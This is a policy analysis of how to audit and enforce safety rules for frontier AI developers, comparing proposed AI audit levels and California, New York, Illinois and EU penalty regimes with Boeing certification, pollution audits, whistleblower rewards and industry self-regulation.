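The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about this change, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS forced down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. In a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

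According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. At least four employees in Boeing's own approval unit who had FAA authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the unit's members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

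The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress instead tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit that does delegated certification work, and assign its own experts to advise them. It must also review critical new design features itself before it can delegate their approval. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command, and the law forbids them to interfere with the unit's members.

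Boeing still employs and pays the people who check its aircraft for the FAA. An expert panel that the reform law created reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against them less likely but still possible. The reform does more to keep the FAA informed than to make these employees less dependent on Boeing for their careers.

The MAX also shows a limit of Gujarat's repeat checks. The danger came from a later change to the program, so repeating Boeing's tests of the original version would have confirmed that it behaved as described. An auditor needs to know when such a change has happened, including in frequently updated AI models.

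### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors use confidential information to check AI developers' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of its best-known model alone could miss a more dangerous version that only its staff use. Auditors would assess the risks of criminals misusing a model, the model behaving in unintended ways, theft of the model or users' data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

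The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Hidden models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
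| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; training logs; computing records; staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to every model; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

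After a three-week audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors might conclude that they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at the highest level, AAL-4, could give rival governments enough confidence to rely on it when checking compliance with a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, a level some outside assessments had already reached by January 2026. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology.

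The proposal handles later changes better than the original MAX certification did. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, once or twice a year, and major events, such as releases, as they happen. Software would continuously monitor a model's behavior for changes. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is weaker on payment. They want standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. But they require someone other than the audited company to pay only at AAL-3 and above. In Gujarat, auditors filed false reports about simple measurements, in audits far less ambitious than AAL-1. Central payment therefore seems worth introducing from AAL-1, especially since it needs no new technology.

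Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such a system. The proposal may still be sound, but their involvement is a reason to want people outside the evaluation business to set the requirements.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on private AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The final law is modest, giving California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

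The law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, so California has no equivalent of the Illinois audit duty. A developer that hires one may choose and pay it, provided the fee is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor may still want to please the client in the hope of being hired again. Developers have some incentive to volunteer, because a court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit does not settle the case.

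Earlier drafts would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more advanced ones, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the enacted version, the agency will instead draw on existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state AI law. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, though a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. Individuals must wait a year before auditing work they were largely responsible for at a former employer.

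The rule on auditors moving to companies they have audited became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for a year after finishing the audit. The law now forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could do both as soon as their work on it ends.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a signed report listing its deficiencies and any gaps in the evidence, but not to send a copy to the state. Under SB 813, verification organisations report to the agency and legislature each year on their methods and funding, but need not report their findings about particular developers. Unless another law requires a company to hand over its audit, it can keep a bad report to itself, as some employers did with their bias audits in New York City.

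The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, and anyone can report misconduct. But the people best placed to notice a lenient audit are the auditor's staff and the company that benefited from it. AB 1405 helps by protecting the auditor's employees if they report misconduct, but it does not create routine repeat checks like Gujarat's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

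In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could have a large advantage over visiting auditors because they may hear about a change to a model before its release. But a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and evaluators who work with its staff every day may grow as lenient as auditors who return to the same factory.

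The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings | Plant and regulator |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard terms limit shopping; independently selected teams at AAL-4 | Someone other than the developer from AAL-3 | A proposed non-profit overseer, approved by government | Directors and executives; sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
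| California's laws | Developer | Developer may pay | State agency, partly through complaints | Developer; no general duty to send it to the state |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer, unless it gives up the choice | Depends on the agreement | No law requires a check | Depends on the agreement |

None of the AI arrangements yet combines outside selection of evaluators, payment from a central fund, and routine repeat checks. Developers could come much closer without a law by paying into a common fund, letting an independent body assign the evaluators, and agreeing that evaluators report serious findings to a government institute and the company at the same time.

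### Are there enough qualified auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging auditors, so a register could encourage poor audits and distrust. The objection has some force because, under AB 1405, auditors are expected to follow widely recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist, and they can register without a test of competence. But without a register, the same auditors could sell the same audits with less disclosure. SB 813's designation process may help more if the agency sets demanding criteria.

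Cost is not much of an obstacle to audits. If a dozen frontier developers each had one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, the total would be $12 million, far less than it can cost to train a single frontier model. Finding auditors is harder, because developers compete for the same experts and independence rules exclude some of those who know the companies best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms combine specialists from several organisations and that an accreditation scheme certify them in particular subjects.

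Repeat checks would also make good use of scarce government experts. An institute with 100 technical staff could not examine every model thoroughly, but it could repeat a random fifth of the auditors' tests on the same model versions. AI tests often give slightly different results when repeated, so the institute would have to allow for random variation before accusing anyone of a false report. Because repeating a test cannot reveal an omission, it would also need to check what the auditor had failed to test.

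### Secrecy and security

AI companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. The files that make up a model can be very valuable, and someone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. An auditor who works for several competitors might also accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

A developer's need for secrecy justifies controlling how auditors see its information more than it justifies withholding that information. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies considering a merger already show confidential records to small teams whose members are barred from using them in competitive decisions. Auditors of AI developers could work on company premises, use monitored computers and face penalties for leaks. An AAL-1 audit does not require a copy of the model, because the auditors can send it questions while it stays on the developer's computers.

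Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees them may train its model to pass them. The testing system must therefore hide both the questions from the company and the model from the auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that does this using secure hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Companies could still use security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a fast way to settle disputes over access. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should count that against it in their findings, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

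## Penalties and the chance of being caught

When an inspector or auditor finds a violation, the firm still needs a reason to stop. If the firm cares only about money, that reason is the penalty it expects to pay. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and money.

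A firm that only minimises its costs will therefore comply if:

p × F > S

Here p is the chance that a firm violating the rule pays a penalty, F is the penalty, and S is what the firm saves by violating the rule, plus any profit from selling a product sooner. p depends on more than detection, because the regulator must also pursue the case and win. If inspectors notice 20% of violations and half of those cases end in a penalty, p is 10%.

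Suppose an AI developer could save $20 million by skipping a safety test. The figure is realistic for a large company. If a new model will add $1 billion a year to revenue, each week of delay costs about $19 million in sales. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter the developer. A $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $100,000, and even if detection were certain, the developer would still save $19 million after paying it.

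Governments can raise either the penalty or the chance of detection. Raising the penalty is cheaper, because a 1% chance of paying $2 billion has the same expected cost to a firm as a 10% chance of paying $200 million, but requires fewer inspectors. However, the firm may be unable to pay, a judge may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for one skipped test, and a mistaken fine could destroy a company that obeyed the law. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects behaviour more than the size of the punishment.

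### Penalty ceilings for AI developers

California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 2027, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *§ 1427. Violations*, 2026). Illinois chose the same two figures (National Law Review). For general-purpose models in the EU, the maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

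The table applies these ceilings to the developer in the example, assuming that it has $10 billion in turnover and commits one violation.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost with a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
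| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | None is high enough |
| EU | $300 million | $30 million | About 6.7% |

Only the EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter the violation, and only if the developer expects a fine near that maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost would fall to $3 million and the violation would be profitable again.

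The EU's €15 million alternative matters only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For a company with €100 million, it is 15% of annual turnover.

Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage tied the penalty to the cost of the computing used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the ceilings as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, those ceilings would be $50 million and $150 million. Even a $150 million penalty would not deter the developer in the example if it had only a 10% chance of paying.

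The state penalty ceilings are more adequate for duties that are cheap to meet and easy for outsiders to check. Publishing a safety framework might cost a large developer $100,000, and anyone can see whether it is on the company's website. If the chance of detection is 90%, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $900,000, far more than the cost of publishing. The penalty is much too small when compliance is expensive and hard to observe, as when a framework requires a developer to delay a release until it has fixed a problem.

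### How to count violations

The maximum penalty under a "per violation" ceiling depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a developer skips the same required test on five models. If each model counts as a separate violation, the maximum is $5 million in California and $13 million in New York or Illinois, assuming the court applies the higher ceiling to the last four.

Counting each day of a breach as a separate violation makes a much bigger difference. Under a federal law against manipulating oil markets, in the U.S. Code's *§ 17304. Penalties*, "each day of a continuing violation shall be considered a separate violation". SB 53 and the New York penalty section contain no such clause. For a year-long breach, California's maximum would be $1 million if a court treated it as one violation and $365 million if it counted each day. A 10% chance of paying the larger amount would be enough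 to deter the developer in the example.

A daily penalty also gives a firm a reason to stop sooner. Under a single fixed fine, a firm that has broken the rule for a week pays nothing extra for a second week.

Illinois imposes a daily penalty only on developers that fail to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of the law, set the penalty at $1,000 a day, and the final act kept that amount. A year's delay would cost $365,000. A pending federal bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Even at that rate, a single violation would have to last 800 days to reach $200 million.

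In the EU, by contrast, the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, but a longer infringement does not raise the 3% ceiling.

### Why firms comply when fines are low

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American firms seemed to obey pollution rules more often than the formula predicts. As Heyes and Rickman (1999) summarise the puzzle in *Regulatory dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still complied a significant part of the time.

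Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat past violators more harshly. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 a year and the largest possible fine is $150,000. The regulator keeps a watch list and inspects half the firms on it each year, so a violator on the list faces an expected fine of $75,000. A firm on the list that considered only this year's costs would violate. But passing an inspection gets it off the list. The regulator inspects only a tenth of the other firms each year, and it puts violators among them on the list instead of fining them.

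A firm that complies while on the list will therefore spend about two years there, at a cost of $200,000, and then violate for about ten years before the regulator catches it again. Violating throughout those twelve years would cost it about $900,000 in fines. Complying while on the list is cheaper, so the regulator gets some compliance without collecting any fines.

In this example, though, the firm complies in only two years out of twelve. If the regulator inspected half of all firms every year, the firm would comply about half the time. Targeting therefore more easily explains why small fines have some effect than why most firms would comply most of the time. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. The results may not hold without these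 assumptions.

Heyes and Rickman suggest instead that a regulator may overlook some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a company has two plants, and at each one compliance costs $60,000 and the expected fine for violating is $40,000. Without a deal, the company violates at both. If the regulator offers to ignore violations at one plant as long as the other complies, the company accepts, because it spends $60,000 on compliance instead of facing $80,000 in expected fines. To an outsider, the regulator seems lax at the first plant, and the company's compliance at the second is surprising because it costs more than the expected fine there.

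There may be less to explain than Harrington thought. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examined enforcement records in Norway, where the authorities inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found. Serious violations were still fairly rare, but firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh penalties. Minor violations, which drew little punishment, were common. Both findings are roughly what the formula predicts.

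Mistakes in measuring compliance can also make it seem puzzlingly high where enforcement is weak. In Gujarat, the private auditors' inflated compliance figures would have made weak enforcement appear to work remarkably well.

Still, money is probably not the only reason companies comply. Some managers obey a rule because they think it is fair or because they want to run a law-abiding company. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes about the penalties they expected. These expectations explained little of the variation in compliance between homes. Nursing homes may attract unusually conscientious managers, so the finding may not hold for companies racing to release a product.

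### Deterrence by publicity

Besides bringing a fine, a violation can damage a firm's reputation, which may lead customers to leave and workers to quit or demand changes. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that received large fines. It generally did so only when the proposed fine exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used that cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace fined slightly more than the cutoff has probably committed violations about as serious as one fined slightly less, but it is far more likely to appear in the local news. Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the fined one. After a press release, inspectors found about 73% fewer violations at these neighbours than at the neighbours of firms fined just below the cutoff. Injuries also fell.

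He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This number is less certain than the finding that publicity works, because it depends on his estimate of how much an ordinary inspection deters other firms. By contrast, the inspection trials found no clear effect on neighbouring workplaces owned by other companies, where employers would have no reason to react to an inspection they never heard about.

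Publicity may deter AI developers less than it deterred the employers Johnson studied. Johnson's evidence suggests that those employers worried largely about how their own workers would react, and the press releases told those workers about dangers to themselves. Newspapers also already cover frontier developers' accidents closely. A regulator's announcement would add most when it revealed something outsiders did not know, such as a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

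### Starting with advice and escalating

Regulators rarely begin with the largest penalty. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argued that regulators should start with advice and persuasion, then move to a warning, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its loss. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. If the firm improves, the regulator should return to milder measures.

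Firms break rules for different reasons. A manager who has misunderstood a rule needs an explanation, and prosecuting him may only make him less willing to disclose problems. A manager who has calculated that breaking the rule is profitable will ignore the explanation but may respond to a fine. The regulator often cannot tell the two apart at first, but seeing how they respond to advice helps. Advice also costs much less than prosecution, which leaves more money for the worst cases.

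The regulators in Norway and Gujarat partly followed this approach by reserving severe punishment for the worst violations. But in both places, firms that expected only a warning went on committing lesser violations. More frequent plant audits in Norway had a negligible effect on violations, perhaps because the regulator relied so heavily on warnings.

Escalation fails if firms do not believe the regulator will use the top sanction. If a regulator has only enough staff to prosecute five firms a year, each violator faces a 50% chance of prosecution when ten firms are breaking the rules, but only a 10% chance when fifty are. Widespread violation weakens the threat, which encourages more violation. The regulator may do better to announce that it will prosecute the five worst offenders, since each firm then has a reason to avoid being among them.

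With only a dozen frontier developers, staff for prosecutions is a smaller problem. The harder problem is that a government may be unwilling to shut off a model that hospitals, banks and its own departments use every day. Foreign pressure may also discourage officials from acting. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. In an open letter, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers over AI anyway, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties when appropriate.

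The EU's AI rules give officials several enforcement options. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can demand information, then evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. The state laws provide far fewer options. Their attorneys general can go to court for a penalty of $1 million or $3 million, but those penalties do little to deter a developer that treats such sums as a cost of doing business.

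### Stop orders and loss of market access

A fine punishes a firm for what it has done, while a stop order prevents the danger from continuing and costs the firm more the longer it takes to comply. Ports apply the same principle by detaining an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. The threat of losing market access can work too, as it did when Volkswagen admitted its emissions cheating.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the AI Office's most extreme measure. If the developer in the example earns a quarter of its $10 billion turnover in the EU, six weeks without that market would cost it about $290 million in sales, nearly as much as the maximum fine. The loss of profit would be smaller, because running the model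 for European customers also costs money. But unlike a fine, it would grow every week the model stayed off the market.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that corrective orders would probably outnumber major fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a single penalty. His forecast fits the arithmetic for large companies.

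Stop orders are a poor way to punish past violations. If a firm can fix the problem in a day, it loses only one day's sales but keeps whatever it gained while breaking the rule. A regulator therefore needs fines too, especially for false statements and for incidents that are already over. An unjustified stop order can also do great damage to a firm and its customers.

Smaller restrictions make the threat more believable. A regulator could block a developer's next release while leaving its current models available, or prohibit one dangerous use. Existing customers would lose little, but the developer would still lose time to its competitors. Article 93 seems to allow this, since it lets the Commission restrict a model without withdrawing it.

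### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance of detection because they see things that inspectors do not. If inspectors detect 10% of violations and employees independently report 30%, the combined chance is 37%, since both miss a violation 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). The penalty needed to deter a violation worth $20 million to the firm then falls from $200 million to about $54 million. Employee reports reduce the necessary penalty most for violations that leave little trace outside the firm, such as skipping a test or concealing its result.

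Employees take a considerable risk by speaking up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Laws against retaliation can reduce this risk, but a former employee may still spend years in court and struggle to find another job in the industry.

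Some American laws therefore pay whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually receives 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Health-care companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees can often use the law. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the entire gap, because fraud against a public health programme may also be easier for employees to recognise. But without rewards, it is hard to see why health-care workers would be three times as willing to risk their careers.

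Rewards for whistleblowers also help enforce rules at sea. Ships must treat oily waste before discharging it, but some crews have used hidden pipes to bypass the equipment, and inspectors in port rarely see this. American courts can give whistleblowers up to half of a fine imposed under the law against such pollution. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on a Princess Cruises ship reported one of these pipes. The company later agreed to pay $40 million, and a court awarded the engineer about $1 million.

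Rewards can also cause problems. An employee who expects a share of the penalty may report a weak case hoping for a settlement, or wait while the violation grows instead of warning managers. Agencies can limit this by paying only when they collect a penalty and reducing the reward for people who delayed without good reason.

The AI laws mainly protect whistleblowers. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports, as Help Net Security explains. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers, but it offers no reward. Adding one would do little while the state's penalties remain so low. Even 30% of the $1 million maximum is $300,000, and a researcher at a leading AI company may own shares worth many times that. A reward of 10% of a $300 million European fine would be $30 million, enough to compensate someone for the end of a career.

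## Self-regulation compared with mandates

Self-regulation saves a government much of the cost of inspectors, auditors and court cases, but the better arguments for it are expertise and speed. Companies know their own technology more thoroughly than officials do, and they can change a private rule as soon as they agree it is wrong. A public agency has to consult, publish its reasons and often defend them in court. OSHA, for example, took seven years to replace its benzene limit after losing in court.

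Firms may also have a reason to police one another. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that were not involved. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company therefore cannot protect its reputation unless careless ones improve, and its engineers are well placed to show them how.

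### Free riders and firms in need of cover

A firm that protects its industry's reputation pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an industry has 100 equal firms, and one of them can spend $300,000 a year on a precaution that saves the industry $1 million in expected damage to its reputation. The firm's share of the saving is $10,000, so it doesn't buy the precaution, and neither does any other firm that reasons the same way.

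Large firms are a partial exception. A company with 40% of the same industry might receive $400,000 of the benefit, and would pay even if all its competitors did nothing. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to join the industry's safety programme if they were bigger, had well-known names or made mostly chemicals.

But a company with a poor safety record also has a good reason to join a self-regulation program. If an accident leads to a lawsuit, the company can argue that it was following accepted practice. Membership also makes it look much like its better-run competitors, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". With this protection, it may put less effort into safety than before.

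An association could prevent this by inspecting its members and expelling those that fall short. However, it depends on its members for income, and antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, limits the penalties an association can impose. Some scholars think embarrassment can work instead, because chief executives dislike hearing in front of their peers that their plants are the worst in the group. The American chemical industry tested this idea for more than a decade.

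### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989 and required all members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning, but it set no limits on emissions. Companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", for example, but chose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

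Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox used the emissions data that American plants must report to the EPA, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

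Members' emissions exceeded this prediction more often than other firms' did, and more members worked in dirty parts of the industry. That alone doesn't show that the programme failed, since a programme for reducing pollution can attract firms that pollute heavily. But in King and Lenox's main analysis, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

The evidence that membership failed to improve firms is stronger than the evidence that it made them worse. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied only on the small minority of firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

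Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the association's members improved no faster than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

Comparing members with non-members is also difficult because firms chose whether to join. If companies with old plants were more likely to join, and old plants are slow to clean up, members would lag even if the programme had no effect. In 2013, two economists addressed this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods was to predict participation from whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, since such a firm had not joined to hide behind the programme. They also used the characteristics of a firm's other plants.

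Economists estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so participants were roughly three and a half years behind. The estimate assumes that early membership of the trade association affected later pollution only through Responsible Care. If long-standing members differed from other firms in ways the economists could not measure, the true figure could be smaller.

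In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same pair estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. This is compatible with the much less favourable findings on pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas routine emissions cost it very little. Self-regulation may therefore work better for hazards that already hurt the firm, where shared advice is useful even without penalties.

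In the early 2000s the association began requiring members to get outside certification, which meant hiring auditors to check their management systems at headquarters and at a sample of plants. This made it harder to adopt the codes only on paper, but a certificate shows that a company has a system for managing emissions, not that its emissions are low. Members also pay their own auditors, which creates the risks found in Gujarat. Both pollution studies end before certification took hold, so they cannot show whether it helped.

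### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power companies saw that another accident anywhere in the country might close all their plants, and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it.

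INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies and usually spends about two weeks watching operators work, questioning managers and checking equipment. An engineer who runs the same type of pump at their own plant is difficult to fool. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best score, to 5.

The public does not see INPO's ratings, but chief executives learn at a meeting how their plants compare. A poor rating also costs money, because the companies' mutual insurer, which requires them to belong to INPO, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Secrecy lets plant staff admit mistakes to the reviewers without the press reporting them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are fair.

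The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs INPO with its power to order a plant to shut down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was losing money every day it stayed shut.

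*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's book on INPO, judged the organization highly successful. Emergency shutdowns, in which a reactor's safety systems stop it automatically, did fall from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. But the many new rules the NRC imposed after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also have contributed. Because every American operator joined INPO, there is no group of non-members for comparison, as there was for Responsible Care.

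American reactors have also run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. By the rule of three, this record is compatible with a risk as high as about one in 1,300 per reactor each year, and it does not show how much INPO contributed and how much the NRC did. There was at least one serious near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage while it was growing.

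INPO probably made plants safer, because its reviews examined actual practice and companies had strong reasons to act on them. The size of the benefit is unknown. Because the NRC also regulated the plants throughout, INPO's record is evidence that self-regulation can add to a mandate, but not that it can replace one.

### Are private standards always weaker?

In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared a public and a private standard for each of four hazards (grain elevators, aviation fires, wood stoves and gas heaters) and found that neither sector was consistently stricter.

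The private standard for wood stoves was stricter than the government's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, required little more than labels and instructions telling owners how to install a stove safely. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had detailed requirements for how stoves were built and how hot nearby surfaces could become. In grain handling, the government standard was stricter about cleaning, the precaution that grain companies most disliked. OSHA told operators to remove explosive dust from the most dangerous areas once it was an eighth of an inch deep, while the private standard was vaguer.

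The public rule on gas heaters seems to have led to a stronger private standard. A heater without a chimney can use up the oxygen in a closed room and produce carbon monoxide. In 1980 the commission required a sensor that shuts off the gas before the air becomes dangerous. It withdrew the rule a few years later, when the private standard required the same device.

Cheit also found that private committees tended to act earlier and revise their standards regularly, while agencies tended to wait for a disaster and then write a single ambitious rule, which they seldom had time to revisit.

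Four pairs of standards are too few to show how often private standards are better, and a strict standard may still prevent few accidents if firms ignore it. The comparison does refute the view that private standards are always weaker than public ones. It also helps to explain why Responsible Care did so badly on pollution. The committees that Cheit studied often included fire officials, insurers and testing laboratories as well as manufacturers. An industry can write a good rule without being the right body to enforce it, and outsiders also gave these standards force. Shops could refuse to stock an uncertified heater, towns could write the standard into their building codes, and courts could treat a breach as evidence of negligence.

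### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more joined over the next year. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting the weights of unreleased models and reporting publicly on what their models could do. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

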